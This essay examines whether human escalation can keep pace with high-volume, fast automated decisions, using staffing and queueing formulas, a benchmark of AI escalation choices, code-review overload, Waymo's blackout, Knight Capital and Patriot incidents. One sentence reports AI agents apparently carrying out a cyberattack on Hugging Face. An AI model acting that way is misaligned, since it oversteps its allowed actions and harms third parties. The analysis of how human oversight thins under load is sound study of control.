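# Whether Human Escalation Can Scale to High-Volume, High-Speed Autonomous Decisions

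## What escalation is and what it must achieve at scale

In automated systems, escalation is the transfer of a case from the system to a person with the authority to decide it. Offices have long done the same when a clerk who cannot settle a file takes it to a manager. But a clerk sees dozens of files a day and has a manager nearby, whereas a payment network or an online platform can decide millions of cases a day, many of them faster than a person could read one. Designers still propose that people decide the hard cases. Whether people can do so depends on how many such cases arise, how long each can wait, and what the system does in the meantime.

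Suppose a bank's payment system makes 1,000,000 decisions a day, each to release, refuse or hold a payment. The bank must carry out customers' instructions and protect them from fraud. For nearly all payments, such as a tenant's rent to a landlord she has paid for six years, both duties lead to the same decision. Then a customer asks to send £8,000, most of her savings, to an account she has never paid before, and confirms the payment after the app warns her. She may be buying a car, or she may be on the phone with a scammer who claims to work for the bank's security team and is telling her which buttons to press. Releasing the money would follow her instruction but might hand her savings to a thief, while holding it would protect her but might overrule an adult about her own property.

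Her payment creates a norm conflict, because two duties apply and require incompatible actions. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) defines such conflicts formally. For each duty, a software agent computes the set of actions that conform with it in the current state *s*. Two duties with sets A₁(*s*) and A₂(*s*) conflict when A₁(*s*) ∩ A₂(*s*) = ∅, that is, when no action belongs to both. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (2026) classifies conflicts by how far the behaviours overlap. In a direct conflict, the two norms concern the same behaviour. In an indirect conflict, the behaviour under one norm entails the behaviour under the other. In an intersecting conflict, the behaviours overlap but neither entails the other. The bank's conflict is intersecting, because only some of the payments that customers order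 go to suspected fraudsters. The rest of the million payments raise no conflict and need no person, which makes escalation easier to scale.

### Where the proposal comes from

Machine ethics, the field that tries to build systems that follow moral, legal and social norms, approached such cases through rules. Researchers generally credit its first implementation to Ronald Arkin's group at Georgia Tech, according to the survey *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018). The group outlined an "ethical governor" for autonomous weapons, a separate module that checked any use of lethal force against the law of war and the rules of engagement. Later designs applied the idea more widely. The "normative supervisor" in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) translates the norms and the facts of the situation into logical statements, then uses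 a theorem prover to filter out actions that do not comply. If every available action breaches some duty, a filter alone leaves the system with no permitted action.

Conflicts between rules are usually settled by ranking the rules, but rankings have gaps. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. GRACE is an architecture that wraps an AI agent in a module for moral reasoning, which lists the permitted kinds of action, and a guard, which blocks anything not on the list. In the example, a patient tells a fictional AI therapist that he is about to hurt himself and asks it not to intervene. One rule requires the therapist to follow the patient's expressed wishes, and another requires it to report a foreseeable risk of harm. Both rules outrank data privacy, but nobody has yet ranked them against each other, so the moral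 module returns both actions as permitted. The choice then falls to the wrapped agent, whose normal job is to pursue the therapeutic task effectively, even though GRACE is meant to keep moral reasoning separate from task performance. A human "Moral Advisor" can object afterwards and supply the missing ranking, but that helps only later patients.

Other designs break the tie differently. In *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024), an agent that must both wait at a bridge and rescue a drowning person, with neither duty taking priority, picks at random, and a moral judge gives feedback later. The care robot in *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (2024) always follows the resident's command when it judges several actions acceptable. That rule is quick and predictable, but at the bank it would release every payment that a fraudster has talked a customer into confirming.

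Escalation brings a person into a case before it closes. *An Algebraic Exposition of the Theory of Dyadic Morality* (2026), which represents moral situations as graphs of agents and those they affect, recommends it when two obligations conflict structurally. Under its proposal, the designer inserts an intermediary decision node, such as human review or an escalation protocol, to take over the conflicting links so that the AI system no longer acts alone. Such a node is easy to add to a graph, but a real review team, such as a fraud desk, has limited working hours and a queue of cases.

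### The parts of an escalation

An escalation begins with a *trigger*, the condition that takes a case out of the automatic stream. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) describes a control layer for software built around AI agents. The layer allows each proposed action, blocks it, sanitises it (lets it through after changes) or escalates it to a human. In this design a trigger can come from a rule fixed in advance, an agent's request for help, or a coordinating program that detects an unusual pattern. At the bank, a fixed rule might escalate every first payment above £5,000 to a new account.

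Sheshanarayana and Magar (2026), in *DiscernBench*, measured how often escalation triggers misfire. They drew 600 scenarios from sources such as aviation accident reports and emergency-management records, and phrased the request in each scenario four ways, some of which applied pressure through urgency or authority. Eight language models then had to comply, refuse or escalate. When a single model answered directly, it escalated on average 3.79% of the cases that called for one of the other two responses. When three specialist agents, for policy, hidden harm and oversight, deliberated before a final agent decided, that figure rose to 28.27%, and overall accuracy fell from 59.13% to 55.48%. Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 7% to 56%, while Llama-3.2-3B stayed at zero, though a model that never escalated would also score zero. The size of the effect may not carry over, because the specialists were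 deliberately told to focus on risk, each configuration ran once, and none of the eight is a current frontier model. Still, in this test, deliberation sent more cases to people without improving the decisions.

The *information handed over* determines what the reviewer can do with the case. A reviewer who sees only "£8,000, new payee, risk score 0.81" can do little more than agree with the score. Knowing that the customer was on a phone call when she confirmed the payment would give the reviewer a basis for judging it. Luo and Leon-Garcia know of no commonly adopted protocol for pausing execution, choosing what context to show the reviewer, representing the decision and resuming work.

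The *reviewer* must have authority over the outcome, so notifying a person is not enough. For example, the care robot above has a rule to report a resident who acknowledges a medication reminder but does not take the medicine. The rule ensures that the care-worker is told, but it doesn't specify whether anyone then has a decision to make.

The system's *default action* is what it does while the reviewer reads. The bank can hold the payment or release it, and it needs a second default in case time runs out before the reviewer decides. Holding the payment can even remove the conflict between the bank's duties. If the duty to carry out instructions tolerates an hour's delay, the bank can satisfy both duties for that hour by holding the money and telephoning the customer.

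The system then has to record the human's *decision* and carry it out. The last part is the decision's *effect on later cases*, which designers easily forget. In GRACE, the Moral Advisor gives feedback in a set form that identifies the impermissible action, the situation, the reason it was impermissible, and the action expected instead. The moral module turns the reason into a new rule or ranking. A bank that treats each reviewer's verdict as a one-off will send its reviewers the same question again.

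### Neighbouring arrangements

Several other kinds of human oversight look similar, and a company may describe any of them as human review.

| Arrangement | Cases a person examines | Who starts it | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalation | Those that meet a trigger | The system | Before the outcome is final |
| Approval of every action | All of them | The system, each time | Before each action |
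| Monitoring | The general flow, with a closer look at anomalies | The person watching | While the system acts |
| Sampling audit | A random or deliberate selection | The auditor | After the event |
| Appeal | Those that someone contests | The person affected | After the decision |

With a human *in the loop*, the system waits for a person's decision before it acts. With a human *on the loop*, it acts while a person watches and can intervene. Escalation combines the two. The bank customer's £8,000 payment has a human in the loop, while the other payments that day have at most a human on the loop. The default action can change the reviewer's role partway through a case. If the bank releases every held payment after 30 minutes without a response, the reviewer is in the loop for those 30 minutes and out of it afterwards.

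In another variant, Arkin's weapons architecture, the person starts the exchange. Arkin told Communications of the ACM that a "responsibility advisor" alongside the governor has two overrides. The negative override works like a big red button that stops the robot from firing. The positive override applies when the robot's rules forbid an engagement but the operator insists on it.

### What escalation is for

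People who recommend escalation have at least three purposes in mind, and an arrangement can serve one of them while failing the others.

One purpose of escalation is to correct errors. The reviewer phones the customer, hears about the man claiming to be from the security team and stops the payment. This works only if the reviewer knows more than the system or can find out more, so this reason for escalating weakens as software improves. If the bank's model came to recognise scams better than its staff, reviewing payments to improve accuracy would do harm.

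Another purpose is to let someone entitled to choose between values make the choice. Suppose the reviewer explains the scam and the customer, fully informed, still wants to pay. No further fact about the payment will settle whether the bank should obey her. *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (2025) describes the view, going back to W. D. Ross, that competing duties hold only provisionally and that careful weighing in context shows what one ought to do all things considered. It also describes the rival view that some dilemmas have no rational resolution. If Ross is right, even this case has a better and a worse answer, and a wise reviewer is again correcting errors. If some dilemmas are irresolvable, only their position gives the reviewer a claim to decide, and it is unclear whether a fraud analyst on a night shift holds the right position. The customer, the bank's board or Parliament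 might have a better claim. Jahn and colleagues say the Moral Advisor could be a user, an overseer, an expert committee or a collectively written constitution, and leave the choice open. This purpose may need fewer individual reviews than the others, since a body with the right standing can settle a type of case once.

The remaining purpose of escalation is to have a person who answers for the decision. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) argues that a person may responsibly make a machine violate a norm only if that person understands that the violation will occur and assumes liability for it. The argument concerns users who push a machine into wrongdoing, but it also applies to a reviewer who releases a suspicious payment. Understanding is the harder requirement to meet, since a reviewer who clears forty payments with one click may be liable on paper without having understood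 any of them. More accurate models do not reduce the need for an accountable person, because a model cannot be held to account.

### Three tests of scale

Whichever purpose a bank has in mind, three tests show whether escalation still serves it at a million decisions a day.

Reviewers must have the capacity to properly examine as many cases as arrive. With N decisions a day, an escalation rate *e* and a review capacity of C cases a day, this requires *e* × N ≤ C. At the bank, a rate of one in a thousand means 1,000 cases a day. False alarms also use up capacity. The lower of the two over-escalation rates in *DiscernBench* would by itself send the bank close to 38,000 needless cases a day, though the benchmark's difficult scenarios do not represent rent payments well. Luo and Leon-Garcia also warn that review quality can fall when approval requests become too frequent or reviewers work under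 time pressure.

To pass the test of time, an answer must arrive within the time budget, the interval after which a human decision can no longer change the outcome. Time spent waiting in the queue, reading and deciding all counts against the budget. Prototypes can easily skip this test. Luo and Leon-Garcia ran theirs 50 times on each of three scenarios, and in the supply-chain scenario it paused for human review an average of 9.3 times per run, alongside some 32 tool calls. A script approved every request. The runs showed that the software can stop, route a case and record a verdict, but Luo and Leon-Garcia state that they did not evaluate human judgment or response latency.

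The test of effect is whether outcomes differ from what they would have been without the reviewer, in the case at hand or in later ones. It is the hardest of the three to apply, because a low rate of overturned decisions could mean either that the software was right or that the reviewers approved everything without proper scrutiny. It also conflicts with the other two. A bank can meet the first two tests by raising its threshold until only five payments a day reach a person, with hours to review each one. Critics of escalation at scale argue that this is how review becomes symbolic.

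## How many cases reviewers can handle

Four numbers determine how many reviewers a bank needs: the decisions it makes each day (N), the escalation rate (*e*), the minutes a reviewer spends on each case (*m*), and the productive minutes each reviewer has in a day (*p*). The number of reviewers, R, is then

R = N × *e* × *m* ÷ *p*

Suppose the bank escalates 1% of its 1,000,000 daily payments and each case takes 5 minutes to review. A reviewer with 6 productive hours a day can work through 72 cases, so the bank needs about 139 reviewers at work each day to handle all 10,000. If each reviewer works five days a week, the bank must employ 195, not counting cover for holidays and sick leave.

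The result depends heavily on *m*. Five minutes is enough to read a file and make a short phone call, but a customer who trusts the scammer may need a longer conversation. At 15 minutes a case, the bank needs 417 reviewers. The lower over-escalation rate in *DiscernBench* implies about 38,000 needless cases a day, which alone would occupy about 526 reviewers.

A large bank could afford 139 reviewers, but growth makes the sum harder. At 10,000,000 payments a day, the bank needs about 1,390 reviewers or an escalation rate of 0.1%. Rearranging the formula gives the highest rate that a fixed staff can handle:

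*e* = R × *p* ÷ (N × *m*)

With R, *p* and *m* fixed, this rate is inversely proportional to N. With a fixed staff, escalation therefore scales only if the share of cases needing a person falls as fast as volume rises.

Growth alone does not reduce that share, because a bank with ten times as many customers will have roughly ten times as many of them on the phone with scammers. The bank can reduce the need for reviewers by improving its software or by having its board settle a whole type of conflict in advance. Raising the threshold for escalation balances the formula equally well, but leaves more conflicts unexamined. The value of *m* is also likely to rise, because software takes over the easy cases first. If the average case takes 10 minutes, the bank with 10,000,000 payments can escalate only 0.05% of them.

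### When volume outgrows the reviewers

Software companies have recently faced the same problem. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues normally review before it takes effect.

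By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the 21.2 of early 2025. He et al. attribute a smaller increase to AI, with a main estimate of 1.46 times, because the raw figure includes company-wide trends. But reviewers had to handle the whole increase. Across the company, pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5, so the load per reviewer doubled.

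The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which a human reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%, and the share that a person approved without commenting stayed at about half.

The staffing formula comes close to predicting this. If each reviewer's total reviewing time and the time per commented review stay constant, 3.1 times the volume and 1.5 times the reviewers should cut the commented share to about 48% of its old level, and it fell to about 54%. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month and gave roughly twice as many silent approvals. Overloaded supervisors also tend to rely too much on the automation they oversee, a risk that He and colleagues cite from earlier research.

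It is less clear what the company lost. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes declined slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps many of the old reviews had caught little. But these measures cover short periods and miss defects that surface later, so He and colleagues claim only to have found no sudden drop in quality. The company was also unusually favourable to AI and set no limits on spending for the tools. Code review also differs somewhat from escalation, because the company had been reviewing nearly every change rather than a selected few. When there was more work than reviewers could handle, they saved time by reviewing less thoroughly.

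Public code shows a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers open-source repositories from 224 organisations that work on AI. People typically reviewed AI-assisted pull requests less often than others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points, and reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code fell for every kind of pull request. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports that about 61% of pull requests written by AI agents in popular repositories had no recorded review. Maintainers may have read some of those without recording a review, so the share that nobody looked at is probably lower.

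### Why a busy reviewer means a long wait

Even when the formula balances, cases can wait for hours. The 50,000 minutes of work would fill 99.9% of the productive time of the bank's 139 reviewers. Cases arrive unevenly, and a reviewer who is idle at ten o'clock cannot use that time at eleven, when six cases arrive together.

The simplest model has one reviewer who takes cases in order of arrival. Cases arrive at random at an average rate of λ per minute and take *s* minutes each on average, so the reviewer is busy for a share ρ = λ × *s* of the time. A new case finds an average of L cases ahead of it, including the one under review. If review times follow an exponential distribution, which means they vary widely, each of those cases still needs *s* minutes on average, even the one in progress, so the mean wait is W = L × *s*.

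A basic result of queueing theory, Little's law, supplies the other half. The average number of cases present equals the arrival rate times the average time each case spends there, so L = λ × (W + *s*). Putting this into the first equation gives W = ρ × (W + *s*), and solving for W gives

W = ρ ÷ (1 − ρ) × *s*

As ρ approaches 1, the divisor approaches zero and the wait grows without limit. The table gives the wait for five-minute cases, first for one reviewer and then for ten who share a queue and receive ten times as many cases. The figures for ten come from a formula the engineer Agner Erlang developed for telephone exchanges.

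| Share of time busy | One reviewer, in service times | One reviewer | Ten reviewers sharing a queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 20 minutes | 1 minute |
| 95% | 19 | 95 minutes | 8 minutes |
| 99% | 99 | 8 hours 15 minutes | 48 minutes |

These are long-run averages, and at 99% a queue may take months to reach its average. With one reviewer, cases would wait half as long if each took exactly five minutes to review. In both cases, cutting idle time from 20% to 5% reduces staff by less than a fifth but makes a lone reviewer's cases wait nearly five times as long. If the bank wants its reviewers busy no more than 80% of the time, it needs 174 reviewers rather than 139.

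Sharing a queue helps because random highs and lows partly cancel out. A case waits only if all ten reviewers are busy, and then only until one of them finishes. The effect grows with size. If each of the bank's million payments has an independent 1% chance of escalation, the daily total will usually fall within a hundred or so of 10,000, a variation of about 1%, which a large review team can easily handle.

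### Cases that arrive together

The cancelling depends on cases being independent, but many causes of uncertainty affect large numbers of cases at once. A new scam may reach thousands of customers in one afternoon. A service that checks payees' names may fail, which raises the uncertainty of the bank's software about every new payee.

Even a weak correlation between cases matters at this volume. If any two of a day's N payments have a correlation of *r* in whether they need a person, the variance of the daily total grows by a factor of 1 + (N − 1) × *r*. With a million payments and a correlation of only 0.0001, the factor is about 101, so the typical daily swing grows about tenfold, from 100 cases to 1,000. Adding customers no longer smooths out these swings, because the shared cause affects the new customers too.

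A surge in cases also creates a backlog that outlasts its cause. Suppose the bank has enough reviewers around the clock to be busy 80% of the time. In a normal hour, about 417 cases arrive and the reviewers could handle 521. Then the name-checking service fails, and for one hour the bank escalates 5% of its payments instead of 1%. In that hour 2,083 cases arrive, and 1,563 remain when it ends. The reviewers can handle only 104 extra cases an hour, so they need another 15 hours to clear the backlog. The bank could avoid this by hiring enough reviewers for the worst hour, but most of them would be idle almost all the time.

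### The San Francisco blackout

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, faced such a surge on 20 December 2025. A fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But a car could also send a request to a remote employee to confirm that it was safe to proceed, and it then waited for an answer.

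This differs slightly from escalation in the strict sense, because Waymo's remote staff do not drive the cars and the driving system may reject their advice. But while the car waits at the junction, it depends on a person's reply to move on.

In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses the service, Waymo (2026) reported that traffic signals were dark from as early as noon but caused no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 PM, requests for confirmation began to far exceed their usual number, and replies slowed. Some cars stood at dark junctions waiting for replies, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 PM and stepped up its efforts to park its cars or return them to their depots. It had already begun returning cars at about 3 PM because its own facilities had lost power.

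Most crossings went well. Waymo's first account, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, and attributes the delays to a "concentrated spike" in requests and the backlog that followed. According to the filing, 829 cars operated in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 PM, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After over 96% of those stops, the car drove on by itself. Waymo's staff or others had to retrieve the car in the remaining cases. The count includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary traffic, so it overstates the effect of the dark signals, but it also leaves out stops shorter than two minutes.

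The trouble lay in how many requests came at once, which a calculation of average workload would not have shown. If the cars had requested confirmation at all 7,000 signals and each reply had taken an employee one minute, the work would have come to about 117 hours. Waymo said two months later that it had 70 remote agents on duty worldwide. That many agents supply 770 hours of work between noon and 11 PM. They also serve other cities, but over a whole day they would have had time to spare. The number of requests remains unknown. The San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance (2026), whose members compete with Waymo, pointed out that the company had not disclosed the number of requests, the response times, or the number of cars that stalled at junctions.

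Emergency services also had to wait for Waymo. The company runs a hotline for police, fire and ambulance crews, and the blackout gave them more reasons to call it while also increasing requests from the cars. The city's emergency dispatchers, who were already taking about 40% more 911 calls than on an average day, made 31 calls to the hotline between roughly 3 PM and 8 PM. The calls took two hours and 36 minutes in total, most of it on hold, and one lasted 53 minutes. These figures come from *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency also filed on behalf of the city's emergency services.

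According to that filing, an ambulance dispatched at 5:14 PM met a disabled Waymo car on its way and arrived 40 minutes late. Another car blocked traffic at the burning substation, and firefighters had to move it before more units could get in. A third blocked a street near a working fire while a dispatcher waited on hold with the hotline. The agency identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 PM and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It says that its records were not made for this purpose and probably undercount the incidents, and that it cannot always separate the effects of the cars from those of the blackout.

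Outside experts blamed the operation more than the driving. Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University engineer who studies self-driving safety, told Fortune that it was an "operational management failure" because the company could not help so many cars at once. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the cars began to have problems. Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, speculated that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could have made delays worse than the staff shortage alone would have. He noticed in the pictures that some robotaxis were blocking others. If one car cannot move until another does, answering requests in order of arrival wastes the staff's time. The simple queue model also underestimates the wait, because it assumes that finishing one case never depends on finishing another.

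### Asking less often

Waymo could have changed any of the terms in the staffing formula. It cut the number of decisions by suspending the service that evening, but only after the backlog had formed. At a city hearing in March 2026, Supervisor Bilal Mahmood said that Waymo needed to be able to call on a much larger workforce in emergencies, The Voice of San Francisco reported. He compared the 30-second legal limit for answering with the 50 minutes that dispatchers had spent waiting.

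Waymo's main remedy reduces the escalation rate. The company can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives its cars more context about the dark signals there, so they request confirmation less often. It also added an alert for sudden increases in these requests so that it can respond sooner. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, Waymo told the hearing that it was also creating a triage-type system for operational problems.

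Marking a region works well when a surge of requests has a shared cause, because one person who recognises the blackout can answer much of what the cars need to know. But a map of the blackout cannot show whether a particular junction is clear at a particular moment. The value of the old confirmations therefore depends on how often a remote agent noticed something that the car had missed. Waymo wrote that it had set up the confirmations out of caution during its early deployment, and that the cars handled most dark signals confidently. Its filing does not include how often an agent's answer kept a car from crossing. If that almost never happened, removing the confirmations made little difference to safety. If it happened even a few times in a thousand, Waymo accepted less safety at each junction in return for fewer blocked roads across the city.

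### How many vehicles one person can serve

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that, as of 17 February 2026, about 70 remote agents were on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one agent for every 43 vehicles. The fleet provided over 400,000 rides a week, so agents could spend at most about 1.8 minutes on each ride on average.

Researchers in human-robot interaction call the number of machines that one operator can serve the operator's *fan-out*. The common formula is

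fan-out = NT ÷ IT + 1

where NT, the neglect time, is how long a machine works acceptably without attention, and IT, the interaction time, is how long the operator spends on it each time. A car that drives for 42 minutes between requests, each of which takes an agent one minute, gives a fan-out of 42 ÷ 1 + 1 = 43, which happens to match Waymo's ratio. The two times are invented, since nobody outside the industry knows the real ones. When the staff of a US senator asked seven driverless-vehicle companies how often their remote staff step in, all seven refused to answer, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

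The formula leaves out waiting time, so it is exact only if each of the 43 cars requests help just as the agent finishes with the one before. If the times between requests and the length of each reply vary at random, as in the queue model above, about four of the 43 cars will be waiting at any given moment, for nearly five minutes each. Later versions of the formula include waiting time and so give lower numbers. A company that sets its staffing by the plain formula would leave its agents no slack even on an ordinary day with no blackout.

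Waymo's fleet has meanwhile grown. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reported in November that the company had recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. To keep one agent for every 43 vehicles, Waymo would need about 105 on duty. With 70, each vehicle would have to take up a third less of the agents' time than in February. Better software may achieve that on familiar streets, but expansion also brings the cars into new conditions. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes them still meeting situations they have no script for as the service spreads to 15 US cities.

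In November 2026, heavy rain flooded streets in San Francisco. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reported that Waymo cars again blocked junctions and that the company paused its service in the city. It is not known whether remote staff had a backlog that day. A car with information about a blackout still has to determine whether the water ahead is too deep, and all the cars nearby may have to do so at once.

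## Decisions made faster than a person can answer

During the San Francisco blackout, a Waymo car stopped at a dark signal could wait minutes for a reply, although it held up the traffic behind it. A car that needs to brake at 30 miles an hour doesn't have that much time. The UK's Highway Code gives the typical stopping distance at that speed as 23 metres, including 9 metres travelled before the driver starts to brake. Those 9 metres take about two-thirds of a second, for a driver who is already watching the road. A remote employee would first have to receive the video and work out what it showed. Hiring more employees would shorten the queue but wouldn't make any of them react faster, so a driverless car has to brake without waiting for a person to respond.

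### The time budget

A person's answer is useful only if it arrives within the time budget, B. That requires

noticing + understanding + deciding + acting < B

Noticing lasts from the moment a case arises until a person looks at it, including any wait in a queue. Understanding is the time the person needs to find out what is happening. Deciding includes getting any consent needed from others, and acting lasts until the instruction takes effect. An alarm can cut noticing to a second without shortening the other three stages.

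How long a person has to answer depends on the kind of harm. A stolen payment does its harm at one moment, when the thief moves the money on, and a later answer is worthless. Other harms build up while a fault continues, so a late answer still prevents some of the damage. In those cases, the loss is roughly the rate of harm multiplied by the time people take to respond.

Payments between UK banks usually arrive within seconds, and EU law gives banks ten seconds to complete an instant payment in euros. No analyst can read a file and phone a customer in that time, but a bank can often gain time by holding the money. Air defence crews can rarely gain more time. In Kuwait in 2003, a US crew operating a Patriot missile battery had about one minute to decide whether to fire at an approaching object, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*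 (2004). In share trading, there is effectively no time for a person to review a single order. One firm's faulty software made 4 million trades in 45 minutes, or about 1,500 a second, and its staff could only decide whether to keep the software running.

Noticing a problem can also take far longer than the rest of the response. In July 2026, a cyberattack on the AI platform Hugging Face had been over for a week before OpenAI discovered that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to the company's technical report.

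### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

The faulty software belonged to Knight Capital, an American broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On the morning of 1 August 2012, one of its eight order-routing servers began sending orders to the market and did not stop. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) later established the cause, and Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

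According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician had failed to copy new code to the eighth server, which still held Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. Knight had since moved the counter that stopped Power Peg when an order was complete, and the new code reused the switch that turned Power Peg on. The server therefore kept trading after it had filled each of 212 small customer orders. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute while the fault continued.

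Knight's staff had almost an hour and a half of warning before the market opened at 9:30 AM, which is longer than the accident lasted. From about 8:01, an internal system sent 97 emails to a group of employees, naming the router and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them as they came in. Nobody acted on them before the opening or used them afterwards to find the fault.

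Senior staff saw a large position building up in one account when the market opened, but they could not quickly tell where it came from because the account held positions from several sources. The monitoring screen did not show the account's limit and lagged when trading was heavy. Knight also had no procedure for when technicians should disconnect a malfunctioning system. The technicians tried to repair the software while it was trading, and removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, which switched on Power Peg there too.

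Knight's staff went wrong at each step, but they did not need to know why the router was misbehaving to unplug it. Under a rule to disconnect first and investigate afterwards, they would only have had to notice the problem and make a quick decision, though such a rule would also cause some needless shutdowns. At the average rate of loss, stopping after 5 minutes would have cost Knight about $50 million.

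Software could have stopped the trading sooner. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account but had not connected it to anything that could block orders. If the unwanted positions, worth about $6.65 billion in total, grew at an even pace, they passed that limit within the first second. An automatic stop at $2 million might also have halted the firm on ordinary days, because other trades passed through the same account. But at that pace, even a $200 million limit would have stopped the trading in less than two minutes. Knight paid $12 million to settle the charges, in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule requiring brokers to control the risks of their market access.

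### The five-second pause of 6 May 2010

Two years earlier, an exchange had used such an automatic stop. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), describes the events of that day. At 2:32 PM, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, futures that track the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose software buys and sells within fractions of a second, began passing contracts back and forth among themselves. That raised the volume, so the program sold faster.

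At 2:45:28 PM, the exchange's software paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, buyers were offering 1,056.50, according to CME Group, which runs the exchange. The price then rose more than 40 points, or nearly 4%, in three minutes.

The price recovered after the pause, but that alone does not prove that the pause caused the recovery. Some evidence that it did is that the fund's program was still selling while the price rose, so the recovery did not depend on the large seller stopping. CME Group had an interest in showing that its safeguard had worked.

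Five seconds was too short for anyone to investigate, but the pause gave buyers' orders time to arrive. That was enough because the market's problem was a temporary shortage of buyers. A similar pause would have done little for Knight, whose faulty server would have resumed sending orders as soon as trading restarted.

The pause also covered only one market. Many firms had programmed their own trading software to stop when prices moved too far, so that staff could assess conditions before resuming. Each stop was prudent for the firm, but together the stops removed many of the buyers for individual shares. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices at least 60% away from the securities' value moments earlier. Some shares sold for a penny, and others for $100,000.

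### Patriot crews in 2003

A firm can stop trading in a falling market and lose only the chance to trade, but an air defence crew that does nothing may die. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army and its allies used Patriot, which tracks incoming objects by radar and fires interceptors at them. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened areas Patriot protected. Patriot batteries fired at all nine, certainly destroyed eight and probably destroyed the ninth. None of the missiles caused damage or deaths.

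Patriot batteries also shot down two friendly aircraft. On 22 March, a battery in Kuwait hit a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to base and killed both crew members. On 2 April, Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White, as The Register (2004) reported. The system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

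The Tornado's crew died even though the decision to fire was made by people. The Patriot battery's screen showed its operators a missile coming straight at them. They signalled the aircraft's identification system, which should have replied automatically that it was friendly, but the system had a fault the pilots did not know about. The battery's own communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the operators had a poorer picture of the airspace than other units. Patriot crews trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The RAF's board of inquiry concluded that if the operators had delayed firing, the Patriot system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

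*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command's investigators found the crew had followed existing procedures and the rules of engagement. The crew had a person in the loop and a minute to think, but nearly everything they could see pointed to the wrong answer.

The scale of the air campaign made such errors likely. The Defense Science Board compared the nine enemy missiles with some 41,000 allied flights, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each missile. If the software recognised every missile and mistook only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would still raise about four false alarms alongside nine true ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be wrong. If it mistook one in 1,000, about four in five would be wrong, and a crew that trusted every alarm would repeat all of these mistakes.

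These figures also show that automatic defence makes sense when an enemy fires hundreds of missiles at once and friendly aircraft stay away, because nearly every alarm is then genuine and there is no time to check each one. The Defense Science Board described Patriot's largely automatic operation as suited to heavy missile attacks but poorly suited to the conditions in Iraq. It recommended giving operators more control, and it expected later wars to involve missiles and aircraft at the same time, which would give those operators more to decide in the same amount of time.

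More human control would not always have led to a better decision. In a third incident, the pilot of a US F-16 fired on a Patriot battery that, according to the Defense Science Board, he mistook for an enemy missile system. The U.S. Army says nobody was hurt. Because people under threat also misidentify targets, the case for supervised automatic defence rests on more than speed. The case against it is that a flawed classification rule repeats the same mistake in every battery that uses it, while a person's mistake is usually limited to that person's decisions.

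The US rule on these weapons is compatible with both arguments. The January 2023 version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not set a minimum time for deciding or require a person to approve each shot. It also exempts some weapons from the special review by senior officials that other autonomous weapons need. The exemption covers systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle one by one, provided that an operator supervises the systems and can stop them.

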